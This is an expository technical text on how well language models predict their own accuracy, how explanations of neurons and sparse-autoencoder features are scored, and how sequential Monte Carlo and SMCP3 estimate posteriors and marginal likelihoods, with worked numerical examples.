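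On questions similar to those it was trained on, a model can estimate its accuracy from what it has learned about how often it answers such questions correctly. On other questions, its stated confidence reflects how strongly it favours an answer. This is useful because a competent model usually favours correct answers, but it fails to identify confident errors, as does agreement among repeated samples. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect some of these errors from the inside, since it can absorb a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they perceive also seems to follow self-consistency more than accuracy.

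The experiment covers only factual questions that models answer immediately. A model that reasons at length might notice a contradiction or check a calculation, and so gain evidence that isn't reflected in the options' probabilities. The results also don't directly apply to models trained with RLCR, which state their confidence after answering.

### Whether a model has an advantage over an observer

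Saying that a model knows its own accuracy suggests that it has information about itself that others lack. A fair test compares the model's predictions of its accuracy with another model's predictions, given the same evidence. Results so far are mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction, whereas Zollo and colleagues predicted accuracy about as well from a separate model's activations as from the judged model's own.

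The HotpotQA experiment's comparison with a classifier is less direct. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the comparison model's responses and estimate whether they were correct. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that sharing one network helps, because the model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. But the two systems also judged different answers and learned by different methods, and only one wrote an analysis first. On the mathematics problems, the classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. These results don't establish that models predict their own accuracy better than a separate classifier does.

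Separating accuracy from consistency narrows down where a model could have an advantage over an outside observer. An observer who has seen the model's marked answers can learn which kinds of questions it gets right, so predicting accuracy on questions similar to the training data requires no special access. An observer can also measure consistency by asking the same question many times. The model's advantage there may be mainly that it needs less computation, since a probe can read the same information from a single pass through the network.

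A stricter test would train a model and a second model of similar ability to predict the first model's errors, using the same marked answers from the first model. The second model would also see several of the first model's sampled answers to each new question. The comparison should focus on questions that only one of the models gets right, so that general difficulty can't explain the result. If the first model still predicted its own errors better, it would have to be using information about itself beyond its track record and consistency.

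## How well an explanation fits the data

Anyone can compare an explanation's predictions with data without trusting the model that proposed it, as with the rules for number triples. The resulting score resembles a measure of confidence but can be high even for an explanation that predicts badly.

### Three rules and ten cases

Suppose a language model proposes three rules for which number sequences belong to a hidden category. A person has labelled ten sequences "yes" or "no", and each rule predicts a label for all ten. To allow for labelling mistakes, assume that the observed label has a probability of 0.95 if the rule predicts it and 0.05 if it doesn't. A rule that gets k of the ten labels right has a likelihood of 0.95ᵏ × 0.05¹⁰⁻ᵏ, and Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into posteriors. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) use the same two probabilities to score written rules in *Verbalized Particle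 Posterior*.

| Rule | Labels right | Likelihood | Posterior, with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.599 | 0.950 |
| B | 9 | 0.0315 | 0.050 |
| C | 7 | 0.000087 | 0.0001 |

Each additional correct label multiplies a rule's likelihood by 19, so one error leaves B's likelihood far below A's. The marginal likelihood, the average probability of the data across the rules, weighted by their priors, is 0.21.

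The marginal likelihood is a score for the whole set of rules. One can also calculate it by predicting the labels one at a time, averaging the three rules' predictions before each label, weighted by their posteriors so far, and recording the probability this average gave to the label that appeared. The product of the ten probabilities is again 0.21, a geometric mean of about 0.86 per label. The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the total logarithmic score of ten predictions, each made before its label was known. Giving every label a probability of 0.5 would yield 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the marginal likelihood of the rules is roughly 215 times that of random guessing.

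### Relative support and absolute fit

Now suppose the person's labels are different, and the rules get only 6, 5 and 4 of them right. The best rule is wrong on four cases in ten, hardly better than guessing. Its posterior is still 0.948 because it gets one more label right than the next-best rule, and one extra correct label multiplies the odds by 19 whether the counts are 10 and 9 or 6 and 5. The posterior measures how much better a rule does than the others on the list (relative support), not how well it predicts the data (absolute fit).

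| Result | 10, 9 and 7 right | 6, 5 and 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the best rule | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.21 | 0.0000016 |
| Posterior of the best rule, with a coin added as a fourth hypothesis | 0.948 | 0.005 |
| Posterior of the best rule, with an unknown error rate | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The marginal likelihood does show the problem. It is 130,000 times lower than before and about 600 times lower than a coin's. A marginal likelihood is meaningful only in comparisons like these, because it shrinks with every additional label. A hundred labels predicted as well as the first ten would have a marginal likelihood of about 0.0000002.

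Adding the coin as a fourth hypothesis, with the same prior as the others, also reveals the poor fit, because the best rule's posterior falls to 0.005. This works only if someone thinks of adding the coin.

Assuming that slips are rare also contributes to the false confidence. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a system that can treat the error rate as unknown and average over its possible values. If every rate from 0 to 50% is equally likely beforehand, the best rule has a posterior of 0.51 in the bad case and still has 0.90 in the good case. Allowing for exceptions can reduce accuracy when the true rules have none. In one such game, about arrangements of coloured blocks, the system predicted 5.35 of 8 test scenes correctly when it allowed for exceptions and 6.55 when it didn't.

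A predictive check tests a hypothesis's absolute fit without comparing it with a rival. The researcher assumes the hypothesis is true, uses it to simulate many data sets, and checks whether the real data look like them. If the best rule in the bad case were true and 5% of labels were slips, four or more mismatches in ten would occur in about one in a thousand simulations. Either something very unlikely happened or the assumptions are wrong. In the good case, rule A has no mismatches, and neither do 60% of the simulated data sets.

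The check depends on which feature of the data the researcher compares. For example, counting mismatches would not reveal that they all involve negative numbers. The check is also too lenient when the same data were used to choose the rule. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 worthless rules, each with an even chance of getting any label right. There is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten labels right and so passes the check.

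Testing the lucky rule on held-out data, which played no part in proposing or choosing it, would show that it fit by chance. On ten new sequences it should get about five right. The test no longer guards against luck if people keep trying rules on the held-out cases until one does well, because those cases have then helped choose the rule.

### Penalties for complexity

A rule can fit any data if it is allowed enough exceptions. One defence is a prior that favours short rules. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* makes the prior inversely proportional to the number of words, so a ten-word rule starts with half the probability of a five-word one. This penalty is very mild. If a rule gets one label wrong, adding "except for the sequence 4-9-1" might double its length and halve its prior, but would multiply its likelihood by 19, making the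 patched rule 9.5 times as probable as the original. If each word halved the prior instead, the five-word exception would divide the prior by 32, which would outweigh the gain in likelihood.

The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility even without a preference for short rules. For example, one hypothesis might be "the numbers rise by two" and another "the numbers rise by k", where k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. If five of the ten sequences rise by two and are labelled "yes", and the other five rise by no fixed amount and are labelled "no", the first hypothesis gets every label right and has a likelihood of 0.60. The second does equally well when k is 2, but any other k gets five labels wrong, so its average likelihood over the twenty values is only about 0.03. This is 20 times lower because 19/20 of the second hypothesis's prior probability is on values of k that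 don't match the data.

The penalty applies only to flexibility that isn't needed to fit the data. If the five "yes" sequences had risen by seven, the flexible hypothesis would have been favored by a factor of more than 100,000. But the size of the penalty depends on the range of k chosen beforehand. Letting k run to 1,000 would lower the flexible hypothesis's marginal likelihood from 0.03 to 0.0006 without changing how well its best version fits. Two researchers with the same data and the same rules can therefore get quite different marginal likelihoods.

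A simple rule that predicts new cases well may still be false if nobody has tested the cases where rival rules predict something different. Fit also can't show which of two possible causes is responsible when they always occur together. To study how children learn about causes, psychologists use a machine that makes a sound when certain objects are on it. If a red cube and a blue ball are always on the machine together, "the cube sets it off" and "the ball sets it off" fit equally well, however many times the machine sounds. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to put the cube on by itself.

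### Can language models judge their own rules?

An early study suggested that language models were much better at proposing rules than at applying them. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it for rules that would explain them. A program applied each rule to the examples, kept the rule that matched the most, and showed GPT-4 the examples that rule got wrong. GPT-4 had up to three rounds and could propose up to five rules in each. The researchers then scored the final rule on examples that GPT-4 had not seen.

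One of the researchers' four sets of tasks, MiniSCAN, requires translating commands made of invented words into sequences of colours. When GPT-4 proposed five rules per round, its final rules got every unseen example right in 85% of the tasks. When it predicted the outputs directly, without writing a rule first, it did so in none of them. When they had GPT-4 apply its rules itself, instead of having the program apply them, the figure fell from above 80% to almost zero.

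A model that misapplies its rule can't reliably judge how well the rule fits, because it is checking the wrong predictions. Refinement also worked less well when GPT-4 supplied its own feedback. It got 46% of individual MiniSCAN outputs right, compared with 93% when the program did the checking. These results are from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models follow their own rules. Checking with a program makes sense regardless, because running a rule takes little compute and avoids the risk that the model misapplies it.

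When GPT-4 revised its rules, it tended to add exceptions rather than start again, which made the rules needlessly complex. In one task on lists of numbers, its first rule was to remove the value 2, and its revised rule was to remove the value 6 if it was present and otherwise remove the value 2. Qiu and colleagues chose between rules only by how many examples they matched, so they did not penalise longer rules. On MiniSCAN, proposing five rules per round solved 85% of tasks, compared with 95% when proposing one. They suggest that selection may have favoured rules that fit the examples but did not generalise. GPT-4 also did substantially worse when one of eight examples was wrong, while people's performance dropped less.

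A model may also propose a rule that fits well without relying much on the data. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o for hypotheses about practical questions, such as what distinguishes truthful hotel reviews from fake ones or funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones. Some prompts included 30 labelled examples, and others only described the task. With the simplest prompt, the best of five hypotheses classified 68.6% of new cases correctly on average, with or without the examples. More elaborate methods of revising the hypotheses gave similar results. Even reversing the labels on the examples often did not change what the models proposed.

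GPT-4o had presumably learned about fake reviews during training. A hypothesis can legitimately come from background knowledge, and this one is accurate on new cases. But someone who gives a model a data set and gets back a plausible pattern may think the model found it in the data. They can easily check by asking again without the data.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model rate the hypotheses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, which included how well they captured the pattern and would generalise. Those that GPT-4o wrote from the simplest prompt without examples had an average rating of 4.00 with a standard deviation of zero, so apparently all of them got a 4. But the best of five was right 68.6% of the time, compared with an average of 62.1%. Testing the hypotheses on labelled cases could therefore help someone choose between them when the ratings could not.

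### Explanations of neurons

Researchers have used prediction to score explanations of language models. A neuron is one of a network's internal units and has one activation for every token of text. An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" predicts where the activation will be high. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) describes an attempt to write and score such explanations automatically for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was shown where a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. Then GPT-4, given only the explanation and some text, predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

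This score relies on GPT-4's ability to apply its explanation, not on its assessment of that explanation, so a low score could mean a bad explanation or a bad prediction from a good one. Like AUROC, correlation also ignores scale, so multiplying every prediction by ten wouldn't change the score.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that even the high-scoring ones only describe a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text.

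These explanations were also inaccurate on ordinary text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. The neuron was active 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fit its explanation, and the text fit the explanation only 50% of the time when the neuron was active. Randomly chosen explanations did far worse, so the originals did contain information. But among these 300, higher scores did not go with greater accuracy (correlation −0.1), partly as expected because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

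The gap comes mainly from how OpenAI chose the test passages. It computed each score on ten passages, the five in which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. The test passages are a kind of held-out data, but they rarely include a case that could show an explanation is too broad.

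Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this objection into a test for scoring methods. They took the correct labels for a concept and either removed half of them, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, or added extra ones, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Some measures use the share of a neuron's active cases that fit the explanation. For a neuron that responds to pets, that share is 100% for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't be used to distinguish them. Only 5 of 18 measures passed both tests. Plain correlation passed, but it failed when computed on top and random passages, as OpenAI had done, because of how those passages were sampled.

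Testing whether a neuron has the causal role its explanation suggests requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues used tasks that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their explanations described.

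OpenAI had also compared its scores with the effects of changing neurons' activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), that comparison supported the simulation score as a reasonable proxy for causal importance. The findings don't strictly conflict, since a neuron can influence a model's output without carrying the concept in its explanation. But people who see the explanation "years" will probably assume that the model uses the neuron to represent years, which the swaps failed to confirm.

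### What later scores measure

Many researchers have since moved from neurons to features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features are often easier to describe than neurons, but researchers score explanations of both in much the same ways, and the scores have proved fragile.

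An individual feature's score depends heavily on which passages are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation test on two models with different random draws of passages. Stable differences between features explained essentially none of the variation in scores, and the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the explanations affected scores much less than changing the passages. Average scores were fairly stable, so looking only at averages can hide the problem. Someone who selects the best-explained features for further study may be choosing almost at random.

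Explanations can also score highly when there is little to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored explanations of these features by having a language model judge whether marked tokens matched them. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained models. The explanations may still have been correct, because features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe. The scores measure how predictable a feature is and can't show that the model learned it.

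In some test sets, a predictor can get a good score without reading the explanation. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the neurons and found that a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages has an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. The comparison still shows that much of the available correlation comes from knowing which passages activate the neuron, without knowing which words do.

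This is the same problem as judging a marginal likelihood without comparing it with a coin's. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score achievable without the explanation, and checking that the score drops sharply when explanations are swapped between features. Some scores pass the second test. On passages cut so that position gave no clue to a feature's activity, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions for 49 features had an average correlation with actual activity of 0.194 when it was given the right explanations and 0.019 when they were swapped. A model can therefore learn something about a feature from its explanation. However, a rule that predicted activity at the same position in every passage did about as well as Llama when that position was chosen for each feature using the answers.

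A newer approach scores an explanation by whether it contains enough information to recover what it explains. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns a set of activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. A closer reconstruction gives the text a better score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can identify a set of activations without describing it correctly, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

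Some evidence supports this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the generated texts were enough to pick the right activations out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers that used the activations directly sorted them into categories better than the text-generating model did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing them in the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Reversing some false claims also made the reconstruction worse, because the reconstructing model had come to rely on their wording. An explanation may therefore be untrue even if every word in it helps the reconstruction.

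## Sequential Monte Carlo

The posteriors of rules A, B and C were easy to calculate because there were only three rules. Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood, which is a sum over every hypothesis under consideration. Nobody can complete that sum when the hypotheses are unlimited, and even a finite set can be far too large. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten records into groups. For 1,000 records, the number of ways has more than 1,900 digits, according to *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022).

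Almost all of these hypotheses fit the data badly, so finding the few that fit well requires a search. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) searches with a limited set of hypotheses, called particles. It weights each particle by how well that hypothesis explains the data and revises the set as more data arrive.

### Weighting random guesses

SMC builds on importance sampling, which draws hypotheses at random and corrects for how they were drawn. The random procedure that generates them is the proposal. If it generates hypothesis h with probability q(h), the weight of h is

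w(h) = P(h) × P(D | h) / q(h).

Dividing by q(h) stops a hypothesis from counting for more just because the proposal favours it. The average weight over many draws is then the marginal likelihood:

Σ q(h) × w(h) = Σ P(h) × P(D | h) = P(D).

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely beforehand. After three cases, B has made one error and A and C have made none. The likelihoods of A, B and C are 0.857, 0.045 and 0.857, so the marginal likelihood is 0.587. A proposal that draws A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each gives them weights of 0.572, 0.060 and 1.143. The average weight is 0.5 × 0.572 + 0.25 × 0.060 + 0.25 × 1.143 = 0.587, which equals the marginal likelihood.

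The correction fails if the proposal can never generate a hypothesis that matters. A proposal that draws only A and B, each half the time, gives an average weight of 0.301 however many draws it makes, and the weights alone would not show that C is missing. *Correctness of Sequential Monte Carlo Inference for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2020) states that anything with positive probability under the target must also have positive probability under the proposal.

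### A run with four particles

Suppose the ten cases from the earlier example arrive in two batches, three in the first and seven in the second. B's only error is in the first batch, and C's three errors are all in the second. The run starts with four particles drawn from the prior, so each particle's weight is its likelihood. The draw gives A, B, C and C.

| Stage | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Particle 3 | Particle 4 | Average weight |
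|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial draw | A | B | C | C | |
| Weights after three cases | 0.857 | 0.045 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.654 |
| After resampling | A | C | C | C | |
| Weights for seven more cases | 0.698 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.175 |
| After resampling | A | A | A | A | |

The average weight after three cases, 0.654, estimates the marginal likelihood, whose exact value is 0.587. The estimate is too high because only one particle in four is B, instead of one in three. An error of this size is normal with four particles, which give a standard error of 0.19. With 400 particles, the standard error would be 0.019.

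The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is 4 when four particles have equal weights and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Here it is 2.617² / 2.207, or about 3.1, because particle B has almost no weight.

Resampling replaces the weighted particles with equally weighted ones. The simplest method draws four new particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional to their weights. On each draw, each of the three good particles has a 0.328 chance of being picked and B has a 0.017 chance. The most likely result is one A and three Cs, as in the table. *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) applies the same method to running programs. Each particle is a copy of a program that runs until the next observation and pauses. The system then ends some copies and duplicates others.

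For the second batch, A's weight is 0.95⁷, or 0.698. C gets three of the seven cases wrong, so its weight is about 0.0001. The ESS falls to 1.0, and the next resampling almost certainly produces four copies of A.

To estimate the marginal likelihood of all ten cases, SMC multiplies the average weights of the steps. With N particles and wₜᵢ for the weight of particle i at step t,

estimate of P(D) = ∏ₜ (1/N) Σᵢ wₜᵢ.

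The run gives 0.654 × 0.175 = 0.114, about half the exact value of 0.210. It gives A a posterior of 0.9996 instead of 0.950, and B a posterior of 0 instead of 0.050. B disappeared at the first resampling, before the seven cases it labelled correctly.

### What the method guarantees

The marginal likelihood estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated runs equals the exact value. This holds for any number of particles, even one, provided the weights are exact and the proposal can reach every hypothesis that contributes to the sum. Resampling keeps the estimate unbiased because it preserves each particle's weight on average. A particle with weight wᵢ gets N × wᵢ / Σw copies on average, each with the average weight Σw / N, so the expected total weight of its copies is wᵢ.

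An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. If we repeated the four-particle run many times, including the initial draw, about one run in five would enter the second batch with only copies of C and give an estimate below 0.0001. The other runs would average 0.264, and the average of all runs would be exactly 0.210.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of the estimate, and the logarithm is too low on average. The failed runs have logarithms below −9, compared with −1.6 for the exact value, and no run is high enough to offset them. When two methods both give unbiased estimates, the one with the higher average logarithm is therefore closer to the exact value.

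The posterior has a weaker guarantee. Chopin (2002) describes particle sets whose weighted averages converge to the correct values as the number of particles grows, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy with four particles. With a single particle, the normalised weight is always 1, so B's posterior after the first three cases would average 1/3, its prior, across many runs instead of 0.026. The marginal likelihood estimate from the same particle would still average 0.587.

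| Quantity | With any fixed number of particles | As the number of particles grows |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood estimate | Correct on average over runs | Converges to the exact value |
| Its logarithm | Too low on average | Converges to the exact value |
| Posterior probabilities | Can be wrong even on average | Converge to the exact values |

### How particles collapse

Resampling made the estimate in the example less accurate. Without it, the original four particles would have ended with total weights of 0.599, 0.032, 0.0001 and 0.0001, which give A a posterior of 0.950, correct to three decimal places. Resampling helps when particles will still be extended at random. In tracking, for example, each particle is a guess at an object's path so far. Copies of a good path can continue in different directions, while extending a particle that diverged from the object's path ten frames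 ago wastes computation.

But resampling can remove hypotheses, and later copying cannot bring them back. After the first batch, there is a 20% chance that four independent draws miss A, the best rule. All four particles would then usually be copies of C, with the same tiny weight after the second batch. In that case, the ESS would be 4, its maximum, and C would have a posterior of 1 instead of 0.0001. The ESS measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the remaining particles, so it can't show that a better hypothesis has been lost.

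Particles can collapse onto one hypothesis even when the data don't favour it. Suppose two rules predict every case equally well and each has two of the four particles. If the software resamples by independent draws after every case, chance will eliminate one of the rules after 4.6 resamplings on average. Each rule survives half the time, so the average over many runs is right, but every run eventually assigns all the probability to one rule. Similarly, after enough resamplings in a long run, all the particles descend from a single early one and share its history.

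One remedy is to resample less often. The example code in probcomp's *GenSMCP3.jl* (2023), a software package for the probabilistic programming language Gen, resamples only when the ESS falls below a fifth of the number of particles. It also uses residual resampling, which is less random than independent draws. This method gives each particle its expected number of copies, rounded down, and fills only the remaining places at random. In the four-particle run, A and both Cs have an expected 1.31 copies each, so each is guaranteed one copy and only the fourth place is random. Residual resampling could not have lost A after the first batch. It would also have preserved both equally good rules indefinitely, because each particle would get exactly one copy.

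### Revising the particles

Revision can bring back a hypothesis that resampling removed. *Persistent Sampling* (2024) describes SMC as a cycle of reweighting, resampling and moving, where the move step randomly revises each particle in a way that preserves the current posterior. A standard way to do this is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which accepts a proposed change with a probability that depends on the new hypothesis's posterior probability relative to the old one's, corrected for how likely each hypothesis is to be proposed from the other.

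If each move proposes one of the other two rules with equal probability, each of the four copies of A at the end of the run has a 1 in 38 chance of becoming B at each move. B is proposed half the time, and the change is accepted one time in 19 because B's posterior is 19 times lower than A's. Over many moves, particles spend about 5% of their time at B, which matches its exact posterior. This works quickly with only three rules, but it can be very slow when every small change to a rule makes the rule fit worse, even though a large change would improve it.

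*Persistent Sampling* describes a version of SMC that introduces the evidence gradually, increasing the influence of the likelihood in steps. If a step uses the square root of the likelihood, an error that would otherwise divide a rule's weight by 19 divides it by only 4.4, so more particles survive until the next revision.

The Metropolis-Hastings move preserves the posterior, so the weights need no correction. They do need correcting after a larger revision, such as replacing a rule after looking at the cases it got wrong. This correction is difficult because many old hypotheses could have led to the same new one. The probability of reaching the new hypothesis is a sum over all of them, which is as hard to compute as the original sum.

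SMC samplers, which Del Moral and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoid this by weighting the whole step from the old hypothesis h to the new one h′. Let γₜ(h) be the prior of h times its likelihood on the data up to step t. The forward kernel K(h′ | h) is the probability that revision turns h into h′. The backward kernel L(h | h′) is a chosen distribution over where h′ might have come from. The incremental weight is

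w = [γₜ(h′) × L(h | h′)] / [γₜ₋₁(h) × K(h′ | h)].

For each h′, the backward kernel's probabilities add to 1, so summing the numerator over every possible origin gives γₜ(h′), as it should. *AIDE* (2017) points out that the algorithm never draws from the backward kernel, which only justifies the weights.

The average can be correct even if the backward kernel is not. Suppose that, as the seven new cases arrive, the proposal draws each particle's new rule independently of its old one, with probability 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. The next table gives the weight, under two backward kernels, of a particle that becomes A. One kernel matches the actual mix of old rules, and the other puts a 98% probability on the rule not having changed.

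| Old rule | Share of particles before revision | Weight with matching kernel | Weight with "unchanged" kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.487 | 0.425 | 0.855 |
| B | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.166 |
| C | 0.487 | 0.425 | 0.009 |
| Average | | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Both kernels give the same average, but the poor one nearly discards a particle that made the useful change from C to A. *On sequential Monte Carlo, partial rejection control and approximate Bayesian computation* (2008) says the choice of backward kernel is essentially arbitrary but can strongly affect performance. One option is to reuse the forward kernel, which *Incorporating the ChEES Criterion into Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) calls sub-optimal but simple to implement.

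*An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2020) shows that these samplers and particle filters, the versions of SMC used for tracking, are the same algorithm applied to different sequences of targets. The simplest particle filter, the bootstrap filter, moves each particle according to the model of the object's motion, without using the new observation. It then weights each particle by the likelihood of that observation.

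For a move that preserves the posterior, the natural backward kernel is the exact reverse of the move. *SMCEvolve* (2026) shows that the weight then reduces to γₜ(h) / γₜ₋₁(h), where h is the hypothesis before the move. The weight therefore depends on how well the particle explained the new data before it was revised, however good the revision is.

An example in *GenSMCP3.jl* estimates one fixed quantity from measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. After measurements of 1, 2 and 3, the posterior is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.58. A fourth measurement of 10 moves the centre to 4. If 1,000 particles follow the old posterior, on average only 0.3 of them are above 4. Weighting them before moving them therefore gives nearly all the weight to a few extreme particles. By the formula for effective sample size, about 15,000 of these particles are equivalent to one drawn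 from the new posterior.

### SMCP3

The obvious solution is to move the particles towards 4 before weighting them. This is easy here because the proposal can draw the new value from a normal distribution, whose probability density the software can compute. For harder problems, a good guess may need several stages. In self-driving, according to MIT News, these are examining video, identifying cars and pedestrians, and guessing where hidden pedestrians are walking. MIT News says earlier versions of SMC allowed only guessing procedures so simple that one could calculate the exact probability of any guess.

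That probability is hard to calculate because a procedure with internal random choices can reach the same guess in many ways, and the calculation must sum over all of them. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018), in *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, note that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of internal choices, so twenty coin tosses give more than a million. For importance sampling and Metropolis-Hastings, they estimated the probability by rerunning the program with its output held fixed and averaging the resulting probabilities. They proved that importance sampling still converges to the right answers with these estimates.

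A guess about the program's internal choices can also replace the sum over those choices. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose between two methods, one of which produces rule A 90% of the time and the other 10%. The program then produces A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The weight formula divides by this probability, which gives a factor of 1/0.5 = 2. Instead of computing the sum, one can estimate this factor from the route the program actually used, by dividing a guess at that route's probability given A by the joint probability of the route and A.

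| Route to rule A | Joint probability | Share of runs that produce A | Estimate with a 50/50 guess | Estimate with a 90/10 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better method | 0.45 | 90% | 1.11 | 2 |
| Worse method | 0.05 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

Either guess gives the correct average. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka prove that, in general, weights computed this way are unbiased estimates of the exact weights, which keeps the marginal likelihood estimate unbiased. They also split the variance of the weights into a part from the mismatch between proposal and posterior and a part from errors in guessing the internal choices, so a bad guess makes the estimate noisier.

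SMCP3, short for sequential Monte Carlo with probabilistic program proposals, applies this idea to every revision of a particle. The user writes two programs. The forward program takes a particle h, makes random choices u and produces a revised particle h′. The backward program takes h′ and makes random choices v to guess the old particle and the choices that the forward program made. The weight is

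w = [γₜ(h′) × b(v | h′)] / [γₜ₋₁(h) × f(u | h)] × J,

where f and b are the probabilities of the choices in the forward and backward programs. Both are products of the probabilities of individual choices, so the software never has to add up all the routes from h to h′. The software doesn't need to run the backward program to get v either. The forward program must report, along with h′, the choices that would undo what it just did.

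The factor J corrects for stretching when the choices are continuous. For example, if a program doubles every length, it spreads the same probability over twice the range, so J is 2. In general, J is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of the map from (h, u) to (h′, v). *GenSMCP3.jl* computes J by automatic differentiation. Discrete choices involve no stretching, so J is 1.

In the example with the measurement of 10, the forward program draws a new value near 4, the mean of all four measurements. The backward program guesses that the old value was near 2, the mean of the first three. Both programs draw from slightly too narrow a range, and the weights correct for this. If they drew from the exact posteriors, every particle would have the same weight. If the old particles follow the exact posterior, 1,000 revised particles are equivalent to about 940 equally weighted ones. probcomp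 reports that a run with 1,000 particles gives an estimate of about 4, as it should.

Some earlier methods used auxiliary random choices in a limited form. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a proposal gives each particle a random momentum and lets it move like a ball on a surface shaped by the posterior. *Incorporating the ChEES Criterion into Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* computes the weights of such proposals from the momentum. The 2022 framework of Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka also covered SMC, so it is a little too strong to say that earlier versions needed exact probabilities. According to Lew, Matheos and colleagues, SMCP3 adds proposals that combine auxiliary choices with deterministic transformations, and software that derives the weights automatically. Mansinghka told MIT News that researchers previously had to work out the mathematics by hand.

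The user still has to write a good backward program. It must not give probability to histories that the forward program couldn't have produced, because no particle would ever represent them and the estimate would be too low. An experiment by Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka shows how errors in a backward program can build up. Their proposal made a series of small random improvements to an initial guess, and a neural network guessed the steps in reverse. As they added steps, the average logarithm of the estimate rose for the first 15 to 25 steps and then fell, because the errors in the reverse guesses outweighed the gains from better proposals. When they instead guessed the steps using SMC with enough particles, the estimates kept improving.

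### Experiments with smarter proposals

Lew, Matheos and colleagues report that SMCP3 can improve estimates of both the posterior and the marginal likelihood while reducing computation. MIT News shows a graph of the average logarithm of the marginal likelihood estimate in the 3D tracking experiment. SMCP3's line is almost flat along the top, while the line for an ordinary particle filter rises steeply from 2 to 6 particles and levels off between 6 and 10. SMCP3 apparently does about as well with two particles as with ten. The graph doesn't show which method takes less computing time, though, because it plots the estimates against the number of particles, and a more elaborate proposal takes longer per particle.

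The experiments on state-space models, which describe a hidden state that changes over time, infer an object's position along a line from noisy observations. A second version apparently has 100 dimensions. The clustering experiments use numerical data and Medicare hospital records. probcomp's *SMCP3 Code Submission* (2023) shows that the researchers ran these experiments with specially written code, not Gen's automatic implementation. Any reduction in computing time is therefore evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how much of that reduction users of the automatic version would get.

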